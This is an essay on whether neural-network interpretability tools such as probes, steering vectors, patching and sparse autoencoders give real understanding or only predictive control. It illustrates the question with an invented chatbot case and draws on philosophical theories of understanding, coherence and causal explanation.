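# Whether interpretability yields understanding or only predictive control

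## What is the difference between understanding a neural network and predicting or steering it?

Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, for the causes of their behaviour. Their work may explain how a network computes an answer, or it may produce a tool, such as a detector that warns of an unwanted reply or an adjustment that prevents one. The tool's builders may have little idea why it works. Researchers tend to describe both results as progress in understanding AI. Whether the tool counts as progress in understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

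### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. An image enters as the brightness of its pixels, and a text enters as numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common such function, as Freeborn explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), replaces every negative number with zero. A layer with input x computes σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is the nonlinear function. A toy network of Freeborn's has 697 adjustable numbers, while large networks have billions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses them to compute intermediate numbers, called activations,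 that vary with the input.

Developers choose the layout of the layers, the training examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention the odd result that some image models recognised a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it up.

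*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) goes too far, if read strictly, in concluding that no one can know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm develops during training. Nobody designed the circulation of the blood, yet physiologists worked out how it functions. Researchers with access to a network are in some ways better placed than physiologists because they can read and change any number in it, although the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

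They also seldom correspond one to one with anything a person could name. A single neuron, meaning one position in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction among its activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that "feature" is used for both the internal pattern and the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters because someone who has found a pattern may still be wrong about what it stands for. A circuit is a set of connected parts, including features, said to carry out one task together.

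Most of the work relies on a handful of tools, which Barez and colleagues define roughly as follows.

- A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. Researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer and fit the classifier to them. If it succeeds on new inputs, the information is probably there. Whether the network uses it is another matter.
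- A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the network runs. One common recipe takes the average activations that go with a preferred behaviour and subtracts the average for an unwanted one. The activations h then become h + αv, where v is the difference and α sets the strength of the push.
- Ablation removes a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what happens to the output.
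- Patching gives a part the activations it had on a different input. If the output shifts accordingly, the part carries something on which the output depends.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Its training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁: the rebuilt activations ĥ should be close to the originals, and the feature strengths z should be mostly zero, with λ as the price of using features. The names come later, when a person or another model looks at which texts set each feature off.
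- An attribution graph traces one output back through the features that led to it. Researchers replace part of the network with a more legible approximation, then compute how strongly each active feature pushed on later ones for that particular prompt. Since the stand-in is only an approximation, the graph can miss some of what the network did.

### Four things one can achieve

Suppose a clothing chain with shops in Britain and France runs a chatbot, and the chatbot sometimes replies in French to customers who wrote in English. (The case is invented, and tidier than a real one would be.)

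The chain's engineers might start by predicting the fault. They train a probe on the activations just before each reply begins, and it flags nearly every reply that will be in French. They can use it without knowing what it detects. They may not even need a probe, since a colleague who reads the logs and notices that the affected messages are short and mention French towns can forecast the fault without looking inside the network.

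Next the engineers change the behaviour. They average the activations that preceded French replies, subtract the average for English ones, and subtract the result from the chatbot's activations whenever it runs. The chatbot now replies in English, even to Parisians who wrote in French, which the engineers learn from complaints. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such successes. The claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than a claim about which mechanism produces it.

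Explaining a single reply is another task. A customer asked, "Is the Lyon shop open on Sunday?" and the model replied in French. The engineers rerun the question, but at the word "Lyon" they patch in the activations from the same question about Leeds. The model now replies in English. They can therefore say that the mention of Lyon switched this particular reply from English to French. An attribution graph might also show the route, from a feature for France to one for French text.

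None of this yet amounts to understanding how the chatbot chooses a language. Suppose the network has one feature for the language of the customer's message and another for the country under discussion, and both influence the reply language. Suppose also that the message feature gets stronger as the message gets longer, so the country determines the reply language only when the message is short. Someone who understands this can predict replies in cases nobody has tested. A short English question about the Milan shop might get an Italian reply, and a short French question about Leeds may well get an English one. A long complaint about Lyon should get a reply in the language it was written in. This understanding also suggests a better repair, which is to weaken the link from country to reply language without changing the replies Parisians get.

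Even then, the engineers understand only one small part of the chatbot, and they may not control it. Networks often have several routes to the same behaviour, so the chatbot could produce French again by another route after the engineers cut the link.

### Understanding why, and understanding a system

Philosophers had names for the last two achievements before anyone applied them to AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding-why, as in "I understand why the house burnt down", from objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject or system. The philosopher Stephen Grimm describes the object of this second kind as a structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways.

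Knowing a fact about a network, even a fact about causes, is different from both understanding the network and being able to predict or steer it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. He knows why the earth is warming, but he has no basis for saying what an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would do to temperatures. A manager at the clothing chain who has heard from the engineers that "Lyon did it" is in much the same position.

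Páez, following Grimm, concludes from cases like this that understanding-why is just objectual understanding on a small scale, so nobody can understand a single decision of a model without some understanding of the model. That is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example for each side. On one view, someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid still doesn't understand why if they have no idea how acid does that. But a cook who knows her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions surely understands why, even if she knows nothing of the chemistry. If understanding-why always required knowing the mechanism, it would be rare. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes instead to reduce objectual understanding to explanatory understanding.

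It seems best to treat understanding here as a matter of degree, as *Explicating objectual understanding* recommends for objectual understanding. The engineers who swapped Lyon for Leeds understand a little, because they have already answered one what-if question. Páez might deny even that. He thinks that tinkering with a model and watching its decisions change yields only weak generalisations, and that real what-if reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. But he was mainly discussing tools that vary a model's inputs without touching its internals. Patching changes the internals, so it is not obvious how far his objection applies.

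The same division appears in AI research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) links explanations of single predictions to understanding-why, and simplified stand-ins for a whole model to objectual understanding. Sharkey and colleagues contrast the older question of why a model made a particular decision with the question of how it solved a general class of problems. The second question drives mechanistic interpretability, the branch that explains behaviour by the causal workings of a model's internal parts. Some circuits describe the computation behind one prompt, and others describe a capability across a set of prompts. These categories match the philosophers' terms only loosely, since a circuit for one capability is still far from an account of a model that has thousands of them.

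### Whose understanding, and of what

Whether people understand a model is a separate question from the better-known one of whether the model itself understands anything. Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" that mimic competence without grasping meaning. Their opponents reply that some real understanding best explains how models manage tasks for which nobody trained them. Freeborn, who thinks neural networks often do understand things in a fragmented way, separates the question of whether a language model understands language from whether that gives it any understanding of the world. Answering these questions would not settle whether people understand the model. People understood their friends long before anyone knew about neurons, and an engineer can completely understand a pocket calculator even though it understands nothing.

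Interpretability aims to understand the network itself, which is different from using a network to understand something else, such as proteins. A network that predicts the shapes of proteins is useful to biologists even if it doesn't help them understand why proteins fold as they do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Sharkey and colleagues hope that researchers who learn to interpret such a network will also find facts about proteins that no human yet knows.

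### The dispute

The two sides in the dispute about interpretability disagree about how much a working tool is worth by itself. Neither side uses "understanding" to mean the feeling of understanding. People commonly feel that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't.

One view is that being able to change a network's behaviour is not understanding unless it is connected to wider knowledge of the network. This view draws on coherence theories, on which to understand something is to grasp how it fits into a connected body of information. The engineers with the steering vector know that subtracting it stops the French, but they can't connect this fact to anything else they know about the chatbot. Apart from past success, they have no reason to expect the same result from next month's version or with a customer who writes in Welsh, and when the vector fails, they can only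 look for another intervention. Collecting more interventions would not give them understanding, just as a student does not come to understand a subject by memorising facts from the textbook. On this view, the probe and the vector could both work perfectly and the engineers would still not understand the chatbot they control.

The other side holds that reliable prediction and intervention are all that understanding could be. This view draws on ability theories, on which understanding something means being able to infer, predict or manipulate in the right ways. Sharkey and colleagues come close to it when they define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. A bolder version drops the reference to knowledge of mechanisms. Suppose two engineers can both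 forecast the chatbot's language for any message, including kinds they have never seen, and can both change it at will with no side effects, but only one of them has a diagram of the mechanism in her head. If the diagram lets her answer a question about the chatbot that her colleague cannot, their abilities were not equal. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what she understands that he doesn't. We accept that mechanics understand engines when they can cope with an unfamiliar one, without also asking them for a theory.

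## Does understanding require a connected system of facts?

Coherence theorists would say that the engineer with the diagram understands how the facts about the chatbot fit together, while her colleague has only a long list of them. Whether that is a real advantage depends on why understanding should need connections and what counts as a connection.

### The student who memorised the textbook

Suppose two students have learned the same forty facts about the French Revolution, including that the king was short of money and that the Estates-General, a national assembly, met in 1789. One can explain that it met because the king was short of money. The other can recite both facts but sees no link between them, and few people would say that he understands the Revolution, even though he knows a lot about it. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything, as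 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Kosso (2007), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that in science, too, knowing many facts is not understanding without a sense of how they fit together.

There is a gap in this argument. If the second student lacks only the links, his teacher could add them to the list, and he could memorise "The Estates-General met because the king was short of money." He would then know forty-one facts and still not understand much. So grasping a link must be more than believing a sentence that states it. Grimm's entry for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology* makes the same point as Páez's greenhouse gas example, using a spilled cup of coffee. Someone who has only a witness's word that a knock to the table caused the spill may have no idea whether a harder knock would also have caused one. If grasping a link means being able to answer such questions,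 then ability theorists are right about part of what understanding is. Coherence theorists can accept that and still hold that there must be connections to grasp.

Philosophers who tie understanding to coherence differ in emphasis. Jonathan Kvanvig, who introduced the term "objectual understanding", wrote in 2003 that understanding requires a grasp of the explanations and other links that make a "large and comprehensive body of information" coherent. Khalifa quotes this in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?* in order to attack it. By 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig was distinguishing a subjective element of understanding, in which the person sees the connections, from the connections themselves. He thinks these connections are the kind already described by coherence theories of justification, which hold that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's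 other beliefs rather than by resting on a foundation. Wayne Riggs (2003) also takes coherence to be what a person grasps. *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* (Carter and Gordon, 2014) applies the same view to whole subjects, saying that to understand a subject is to grasp the relations that make its propositions cohere.

Catherine Elgin holds the most thoroughly holistic version of this view. She argued in 1996 that much of science and art aims at understanding more than at knowledge. For her, a single claim gets its standing from the body of information it belongs to. In *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (1999), she calls a list of facts that every fourth grader should know "slightly silly" and requires that a person's commitments support one another and also have some independent support.

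### Understanding as unification

Related theories come from the philosophy of science. Newton's laws cover the planets, the tides and cannonballs, and people plausibly understood all three better once they no longer needed a separate explanation for each. Michael Friedman, in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), argued instead that the best explanations let scientists derive the most conclusions by reusing the fewest patterns of argument. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, in *Outline of a Theory of Scientific Understanding* (1994), proposed that understanding a phenomenon means knowing how it fits into what one already accepts.

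Applied to neural networks, the last proposal can favor explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to what the network computes. Engineers who already think in terms of countries and languages will find it easy to fit in a feature for France, whether or not the network divides things up that way. That fit with what they already accept is a good part of what makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. Friedman's and Kitcher's versions are less vulnerable to this problem, because an account that needs one mechanism where another needs five is simpler no matter who reads it. But they need a rule for what counts as a single law, since joining two laws with "and" makes one law without adding any understanding.

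### Measuring coherence

Coherence is often considered vague. In *The Omniscienter*, Kosso compares the fit that marks understanding to harmony and inevitability in music and literature. The comparison is suggestive, but it would not help two engineers who disagree about a circuit. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt give the most precise definition of coherence.

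Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, begin with a set of elements, which here will be claims. Some pairs of claims fit together, for instance because one explains the other, and each such pair has a positive constraint between them. Other pairs conflict or compete, and have a negative constraint. Every constraint has a weight w, which says how strong it is. The task is to divide the claims into a set A to accept and a set R to reject:

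- a positive constraint is satisfied if both claims are in A or both are in R;
- a negative constraint is satisfied if one claim is in A and the other is in R.

The coherence of a division is W, the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies. The best division has the highest W. Dividing W by W*, the total weight of all constraints, gives a score between 0 and 1.

Here is an example, with invented numbers. The clothing chain's engineers find a feature that is active before many of the French replies, and they disagree about whether it stands for France or for French text in the customer's message. They have three observations.

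- English messages about the Lyon shop activate the feature strongly. The France hypothesis explains this (weight 3).
- French messages about the Lyon shop also activate it strongly. Both hypotheses explain this (weight 2 each).
- French messages that mention no place activate it faintly. The French-text hypothesis explains this (weight 1).

The hypotheses compete, so a negative constraint with weight 4 connects them. The total W* is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 12. If the engineers accept all three observations, four divisions remain.

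| Accepted hypotheses | Satisfied weights | W | W/W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| France only | 3 + 2 + 4 | 9 | 0.75 |
| French text only | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Both | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Neither | none | 0 | 0 |

The France hypothesis wins, although it leaves the faint responses unexplained.

The France hypothesis loses its lead if the engineers may reject observations too. If they accept it and deny that the faint responses ever happened, they satisfy everything except the link between French text and the second observation, and W rises to 10. But the French-text hypothesis also reaches 10 if they accept it and deny that English messages about the Lyon shop ever activated the feature. Worse, they could accept everything they had rejected and reject everything they had accepted, and W would still be 10. This holds for every problem of this form, because the rules depend only on whether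 two claims are accepted or rejected together. Coherence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer an account to its exact reverse. Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this by giving priority to the results of observation and experiment, though a result that fits badly with everything else can still be rejected.

The weights are a harder problem. Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, objects to Thagard's account of ethics on the grounds that people can agree about past cases and still disagree about the weights, which give different answers in new cases. Thagard's program did better in the history of science, where it used the same settings each time and picked the right theory in several disputes, such as Copernicus against Ptolemy, but the outcomes of those disputes were already known. There is no comparable set of settled disputes about features in language models.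 If the engineers decide that the faint responses are as important as the strong ones and raise their weight from 1 to 3, accepting both hypotheses scores 10 and accepting the France hypothesis alone scores 9, so they will conclude that the feature does two jobs.

They could get the same result without changing the weights. Suppose they split the third observation into three, saying that the feature responds faintly to French messages about parcels, to French messages about refunds and to French messages about missing buttons. Each has weight 1, so accepting both hypotheses again beats accepting France alone by 10 to 9. The engineers have only used more sentences to describe the same logs. Guarini finds this fault in Thagard's measure and gives a simpler example. A shirt with red in it is coloured, and the argument for calling it coloured does not get stronger if the shirt also has blue in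 it. This problem resembles the one about counting laws.

Finding the best division exactly is also impractical when there are many claims. A set of 100 claims has 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions, more than 10³⁰, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that, on a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method finds the best one in every case. They also describe approximate methods, one of which always reaches at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible W. So nobody will calculate exactly which account of a large network is the most coherent. This matters less than it might, since scientists have never calculated it for anything else either. The measure is useful mainly because using it requires people to say what they think explains what, and how strongly.

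### Which connections count

Khalifa grants that people who grasp more connections understand better, other things being equal, but he denies that coherence is the reason. In his example, Andy asks a huge number of independent experts about stomach ulcers. They all tell him that bacteria explain why some people get ulcers, but none mentions any evidence. Betty asks nobody and instead studies a smaller number of experiments in detail, using them to rule out the rival explanations. Each expert gives Andy another claim that fits with his belief, so with enough experts his beliefs will be more coherent than Betty's, even though she clearly understands ulcers better.

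A coherence theorist can answer that Andy's belief is connected to facts about experts, while the experiments connect Betty's to facts about stomachs. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that more connections between beliefs are always better. Khalifa's Eberhard knows everything Betty knows and also speaks German. He can draw many inferences that she can't, from English sentences about ulcers to German ones, but he doesn't understand ulcers any better than she does.

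Khalifa would judge understanding by its closeness to scientific knowledge rather than by coherence. Someone understands better if they have considered the plausible explanations, compared them against the evidence and come to a true belief that could not easily have been false. On this view, the connections between facts are a by-product of good testing. In support, he searched 27 papers by ulcer researchers and found "statistic" 56 times, "analog" 4 times and "cohere" not once. This is weak evidence, because people can care about fit without using the word, and his own account of the ulcer research includes a case where fit mattered. Doctors had assumed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. The bacterial explanation became plausible only when researchers found that the bacteria burrow beneath the stomach's mucous layer and make enzymes that neutralise the acid. The discovery removed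 a conflict between the explanation and what doctors believed about stomachs, which a coherence theorist would expect to matter.

Unlike Andy, Betty has a set of beliefs whose connections correspond to something in the stomach. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's distinction between explanatory internalism and explanatory externalism. Internalists hold that the connections a person grasps in understanding something are logical relations among beliefs. Kim attributed this view to Carl Hempel, who held that to explain why a metal bar rusted is to derive a sentence about the rust from a law and a description of the conditions. Kim complained that on this view "all action takes place within the epistemic system". Externalists hold that the connections are in the world. For example, the rust depends on the moisture, whatever anyone believes.

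Coherence is a relation among beliefs or claims, so coherence theories are internalist by Kim's test. Some of their defenders have welcomed this. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, reports Linda Zagzebski's argument that the connection a person sees must be internal, because nobody can "see" what isn't open to their mental view. But this argument confuses what people understand with what they use to understand it. John Greco, also cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, makes a comparison with a map of Manhattan. A visitor looks at the map, but she uses it to understand the streets.

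An engineer's connected beliefs count as understanding a network only if the connections between them match how the network's parts depend on one another. A coherence score doesn't guarantee this match, and it can't record the direction of a dependence because coherence is symmetric. If the France feature fits with a French reply, the reply fits equally well with the feature. Dependence, however, usually has one direction. Changing the feature may change the reply, but not the reverse, because the feature was active before the reply began. Thagard's method does use claims about what explains what, which have a direction, but people have to supply them before the calculation starts. For a network, that means first finding out which parts depend on which, and this is most of the work.

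### The coherent delusion

Suppose one of the engineers becomes convinced that a resentful former colleague is hiding in the chatbot's weights. The engineer says that the chatbot uses French because the colleague came from Lyon, that complaints peak on Mondays because he hated Mondays, and that retraining has not removed him because he has learned to hide. Every new fault fits this story, and so does every test that finds nothing. The engineer accepts all the observations in the logs, so giving priority to observation does not help to reject the story. Thagard's full theory lowers the score of an explanation that needs many hypotheses, but the single hypothesis of a malicious former colleague can explain nearly anything.

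Nobody would say that the engineer understands the chatbot. Things make sense to him, which Riggs calls "intelligibility" and Grimm calls "subjective understanding". The obvious fix is to require that the beliefs also be true, and Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, consider how strict this requirement should be. If no beliefs had to be true, delusions would count as understanding, and there would be no reason to take back praise for someone's grasp of quantum mechanics after learning that all his books were shams. If every belief had to be true, one mistake about a minor point would disqualify an expert. Like Kvanvig, they require the central beliefs to be true, but they don't say what makes a belief central.

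Elgin thinks even this is too strict. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) she points out that science relies on idealisations and models that are, strictly speaking, false. She also gives examples of people who believe the falsehood. A child who thinks humans descended from apes, when humans and the other great apes share an ancestor, has some grasp of evolution. Copernicus thought that the earth moved around the sun in a circle, and his theory was still a great advance on Ptolemy's.

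The argument from idealisations is easier to answer. Duncan Pritchard replies that a physicist can use the ideal gas law without believing anything false, because she knows that it is a useful fiction and that no gas fits it exactly. This reply doesn't cover the child or Copernicus, who believed what they said. But it seems reasonable to credit their understanding to what they got right. The earth does go around the sun in a nearly circular orbit, and humans and chimpanzees are related. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strict truth condition against Elgin's arguments. Whichever side is right about the word "understanding", both can agree that Copernicus would have understood more if he had known that orbits are elliptical.

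The point about idealisations applies to interpretability because an attribution graph describes a simplified stand-in for part of the network. Engineers who know roughly where the stand-in differs from the network are in the physicist's position, while those who mistake the graph for the network itself are at best in Copernicus's.

The truth condition deals with the resentful ex-colleague, but it deals with more ordinary mistakes only if it covers the connections between facts as well as the facts themselves. Suppose an engineer correctly believes that the France feature is active before the French replies, but wrongly believes that it causes them. In fact, the word "Lyon" causes both by separate routes. Her observations are all true and her account is coherent, but the link she draws is false. On a theory that distinguishes understanding from a list by its links, a false link should be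 the worst kind of error. It seems best to count beliefs about what depends on what among the central beliefs.

Kvanvig thinks it doesn't matter for understanding how someone came to have a true and connected account, as long as it fits the evidence they had. He imagines a reader with a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig says she can come to understand the subject. Pritchard and others find this implausible. Whether or not she understands it, she couldn't defend a page if anyone questioned it. Similarly, an engineer who guessed the right circuit couldn't defend the guess if a colleague proposed another.

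People can also understand a false theory. In Carter and Gordon's example, Helena studies Ptolemy's astronomy, draws all the epicycles and gets a perfect score in her exam. They say that she understands the theory only if she realises it is wrong, because her beliefs then take the form "according to Ptolemy, the sun goes around the earth", which is true. This keeps the requirement that her beliefs be true, but it oddly implies that Ptolemy did not understand his own astronomy. It would be simpler to say that he understood the theory but misunderstood the heavens. Similarly, someone can fully understand a published account of a circuit without understanding the circuit, if the account is wrong.

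### The unplugged dryer

Delusions suggest that coherence is not sufficient for understanding, and some everyday cases suggest that it is not necessary either. Carter and Gordon describe a woman whose tumble-dryer has stopped working. She looks behind it, sees that it is unplugged, and understands why it stopped, without needing to know any electrical theory or how dryers work. They contrast this with understanding why M-theory in physics requires eleven dimensions, which nobody can do without a lot of background knowledge.

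Carter and Gordon used the dryer example against Pritchard's claim that understanding why something is so always requires significant skill or overcoming a significant obstacle. They weren't arguing against coherence theories, but the example is just as much of a problem for anyone who says that all understanding requires a "large and comprehensive" body of information.

The usual response is that the coherence theory was only ever about objectual understanding, such as understanding dryers. Lauren understands why the dryer stopped, but she does not understand dryers. Carter and Gordon's own conclusion lends support to this response. They compare a novice fire officer, who sees faulty wiring and correctly concludes that it burned the house down, with a scientist who reaches the same conclusion after studying the wiring and the chemistry of the fire. Both understand why the house burned down,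 but the scientist can answer many more questions and easily see how new evidence fits in, because she has what they call rich objectual understanding in the background.

Khalifa would object to limiting the requirement to objectual understanding, because he thinks that objectual understanding reduces to understanding explanations. If it does, a condition on understanding dryers can't be completely different in kind from a condition on understanding why one has stopped. But the limit may not be necessary. Grimm suggests that even understanding why the coffee spilled involves a small structure, in which one thing depends on another. Lauren has such a structure too, since she knows that dryers run on electricity, that it arrives through the plug, and that this one would probably start if she plugged it back in. A visitor who had never heard of electricity, and was told that the dryer stopped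 because it was unplugged, would know only that some machines have to be attached to the wall.

So the dryer example refutes the claim that understanding requires a large system of facts, but not the claim that it requires some connection between facts. Khalifa describes, but rejects, a version of the coherence theory that fits this well. It says that if two people have the same true explanation, the one for whom it is more central to a more coherent set of beliefs understands better. On that version, Lauren has some understanding and an electrician has more.

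Engineers who subtract a steering vector and get English replies are less like Lauren than like someone who has found that her dryer starts when she kicks it. She correctly believes that kicking starts the dryer, and that may be all she needs to dry her washing. But she has no belief about why kicking works. If she knew that a wire was loose, for example, she could predict when kicking would stop working.

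### What a connected account of a network would need

A connected account of the French replies would have to begin inside the network. It should describe which parts affect which, in what direction and under what conditions. For example, it could include that the word "Lyon" activates the France feature, that the France feature promotes French text, and that the length of the customer's message limits how much this matters. A long and accurate list of features that are active before French replies would not be enough because, like the memorising student's knowledge, it would leave out how the facts are connected.

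The account should also connect this behaviour to others. If the feature stands for France, it probably also influences whether the chatbot quotes prices in euros or can identify French public holidays. The engineers can test this by weakening the feature. If the chatbot stops replying in French but still quotes prices in euros, it may have another mechanism for choosing euros, or the feature may have less to do with France than they thought. Either way, they learn something about both behaviours. An account that covers only the fault they set out to fix doesn't allow this check, so Kitcher would probably rate it lower as well.

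Links to training are less clearly necessary. A watchmaker can understand how a watch works without knowing who made it or why. But training may explain why the network has this mechanism. Perhaps it developed because most of the training texts about shops in Lyon were in French. If so, the chatbot should sometimes answer questions about Milan in Italian, but should hardly ever answer questions about Dublin in Irish, because most writing about Dublin is in English. Someone who knew only the circuit for French would have no reason to expect this difference.

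A connected account of a network provides understanding only if it is true of the network, including its claims about which parts depend on which. Coherence can help engineers choose which account to test first and find conflicts among their beliefs. It can't replace testing, particularly because more than one circuit may fit the same observations equally well. Engineers would have to intervene on the parts named in the account and check whether the other parts respond as they should if the account is true.

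## Can the ability to predict and intervene be understanding by itself?

According to the strongest version of the ability theory, engineers who could perfectly predict and steer a network would fully understand it, even if they had no account of how it works. An older, simpler version based on prediction alone faced problems that any newer version has to avoid.

### Explanation as prediction

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event and predicting it require the same reasoning. He proposed this with Paul Oppenheim in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) and returned to it in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962). An astronomer who predicts Tuesday's eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion can offer the same deduction on Wednesday as an explanation. If Hempel was right, anyone who can predict a chatbot's replies from general laws can also explain them.

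The standard objection is that we can deduce a fact correctly without explaining it, as the example of a flagpole shows. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With a 10-metre pole and the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 metres long, and the deduction explains why. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan θ. This deduction uses the same law and is just as reliable, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, which is 10 metres because somebody ordered a pole that tall.

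Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel could reply that "storms follow falling barometers" is not a real law, since barometers break. But that reply doesn't work for the flagpole, where the geometry always holds. The clothing chain's probe may well be similar to the barometer, predicting the French replies by reading something that only accompanies their cause.

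Stephen Toulmin argued in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) that Babylonian astronomers could forecast the heavens without understanding them. They predicted eclipses by doing arithmetic on long runs of records. They used regularities in these records, such as the return of eclipses after 223 lunar months (a little over eighteen years), but had no account of what the moon was or why it should go dark. Toulmin contrasted them with the Greeks of Ionia, who had many ideas about what the heavenly bodies were but could forecast very little.

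An ability theorist doesn't have to say that the Babylonians understood eclipses, because they lacked other relevant abilities. They could not have said that there would be a solar eclipse at every new moon if the moon's orbit were not tilted relative to the earth's. Nor could they have said, from the tables alone, whether similar arithmetic should work for earthquakes. So perhaps the only mistake was to pick prediction as the ability that matters.

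### What would happen if things were different

The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain something is to show what it depends on, in a way that lets people answer what-if questions about it. The dependence has to hold under interventions. He defines an intervention on X as a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. If some intervention on X would change Y, X is causally relevant to Y.

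Considering interventions resolves both problem cases for Hempel's account of explanation. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole's height. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm.

On Woodward's account, an explanation is deeper when it covers a wider range of changes. Someone who has found that a particular spring stretches by one centimetre for every newton of pull can say what two newtons would do. She can therefore explain a little, though her rule fails if she pulls hard enough to bend the spring out of shape. An engineer may know that the stiffness of a coil spring is roughly Gd⁴ / 8D³n, where G measures the rigidity of the metal, d is the thickness of the wire, D is the width of the coil and n is the number of turns. He can also say that wire twice as thick would make the spring sixteen times as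 stiff. Both can explain why the spring stretched by two centimetres, but the engineer's explanation also covers springs with other dimensions and metals, including many that nobody has made.

A steering vector that works passes Woodward's minimal test. When the engineers at the clothing chain change the activations but not the customer's message, the reply comes out in English. They can therefore answer at least one what-if question about the reply, so on Woodward's view they can explain a little. The reply was in French rather than English because the activations lay too far in the direction v.

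Explaining the French replies by citing v sounds nearly circular, because the engineers made v by subtracting the average for English replies from the average for French ones. Molière's doctor gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But the explanation isn't quite empty, since the engineers could have found that no single direction at that layer made any difference, or that the network had not yet settled on a language at that point. A more serious worry is that the intervention may have changed more than one thing. The messages that drew French replies also mentioned France more often and were shorter, and v may partly reflect those differences. The engineers know that something in v affects the reply, but not which part.

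Some philosophers would allow that people can come to understand a system by handling it, before anybody has a theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people may first grasp how things are connected by physically manipulating them, and form a mental map only later. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, extend the idea to scientists who learn about the world by manipulating models of it. Engineers who spend weeks adding and subtracting vectors probably learn something this way. But what they learn seems to be which changes lead to which others, so it is limited by the changes they have tried.

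### Which abilities?

Woodward's theory is about explanations, which can exist even if nobody reads them, whereas ability theories are about what a person must be able to do to understand something. Ability theories differ a good deal over which abilities are needed, and under most of them, understanding requires much more than control.

Henk de Regt ties understanding to intelligible theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. In de Regt's 2017 version, a scientist understands a phenomenon if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. The explanation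 doesn't have to be true. By this standard, the steering engineers don't understand the French replies, because they have no theory to draw consequences from.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, thinks this asks too much. He borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Lipton about Galileo's argument that heavy things do not fall faster than light ones. If heavy things fell faster, a light weight tied to a heavy one would hold it back, and the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy weight, so it should also fall faster. Someone who follows this argument understands why the rate of fall can't depend on weight, even though she has learned no theory of gravity.

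Alison Hills offers the most detailed list of abilities. Her subject is understanding why, and she describes it as a kind of "cognitive control" over the relation between a fact and the reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six abilities that she requires. Applied to the French reply about the Lyon shop, they would be the abilities to

- follow someone else's explanation of why the reply was in French;
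- explain it in one's own words;
- conclude, from the fact that a short message mentions Lyon, that the reply will probably be in French;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that a message about Milan will get an Italian reply;
- give the mention of Lyon as the reason, when told about the French reply;
- give the mention of Milan as the reason, when told about an Italian one.

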